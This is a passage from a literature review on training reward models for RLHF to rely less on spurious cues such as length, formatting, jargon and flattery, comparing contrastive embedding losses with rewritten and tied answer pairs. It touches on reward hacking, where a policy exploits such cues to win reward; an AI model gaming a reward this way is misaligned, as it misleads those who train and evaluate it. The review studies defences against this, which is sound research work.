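There is little evidence that adding a contrastive loss on the embeddings reduces reliance on sentence length. Two papers from 2024 add such a loss, but neither tests the effects of length or style.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, noticed that their reward model gave chosen and rejected answers very similar embeddings. They trained it on

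$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rm}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} .$$

The version that worked best uses the SimCSE loss as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$, with $\beta=1$. The positive is the same prompt and answer, encoded again with different dropout. They also tried SwAV, and versions that used the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers.

GPT-4 judged language models trained with the contrastive reward models to be slightly better than the baseline. According to the abstract, contrastive learning improves generalisation, but the paper's out-of-distribution results don't test this because they are for a separate method, MetaRM. MetaRM trains the reward model to keep telling answers apart as the language model's output changes, and it beat ordinary training on prompts from new datasets.

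There is no reason to expect that term to remove a length cue, because both views of an answer have the same length, format and tone. By the reasoning in *ESimCSE*, it could even strengthen the cue.

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, choose different pairs. Their positive pair consists of the embeddings $h_i$ and $h_j$ of an earlier and a later word in the preferred answer. Their negative pair combines a word from the preferred answer, $h_m$, with one from the rejected answer, $h'_n$. Written so that lower is better, the added loss is

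$$-\log\sigma\big(\cos(h_i,h_j)\big)-\log\big(1-\sigma(\cos(h_m,h'_n))\big).$$

The probability that a correct solution to a maths problem scores above an incorrect one rose by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks that supplied the training problems, and by an average of 0.04 on five others, which served as an out-of-distribution test. This is decent evidence of better generalisation to new maths problems. But each positive pair is two words from the same answer, which share its formatting and tone, so these pairs don't discourage style cues either.

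### Answer pairs that change a cue

More recent work does vary the cue, but it trains on preferences between answers rather than on similarity between embeddings. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on new comparisons that favour the original chosen answer over a rejected answer rewritten to have more of the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the drop came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

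The design of the pairs may explain the mixed result. The feature always appears in the losing answer, so the model learns to penalise it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead defines the goal as a reward that stays the same when only the length changes. Labelling an answer and a padded copy of it as a tie would train for that goal more directly.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use ties without altering cues such as length. They pair two existing answers with an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer helps with that question, so the model should learn to ignore their other differences. Other pairs contrast an answer with a copy that is better or worse in one respect that matters, such as accuracy. The method doesn't require anyone to name the cues. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models,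 rose by up to 5.4%, but this overall score doesn't show how much of the gain comes from relying less on length.

Two papers include more direct checks. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone, then measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes and whether the preference flips. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses artificial data in which the core and spurious features are known. It keeps the core features of 10,000 preferred answers fixed and redraws the spurious features eight times per answer.
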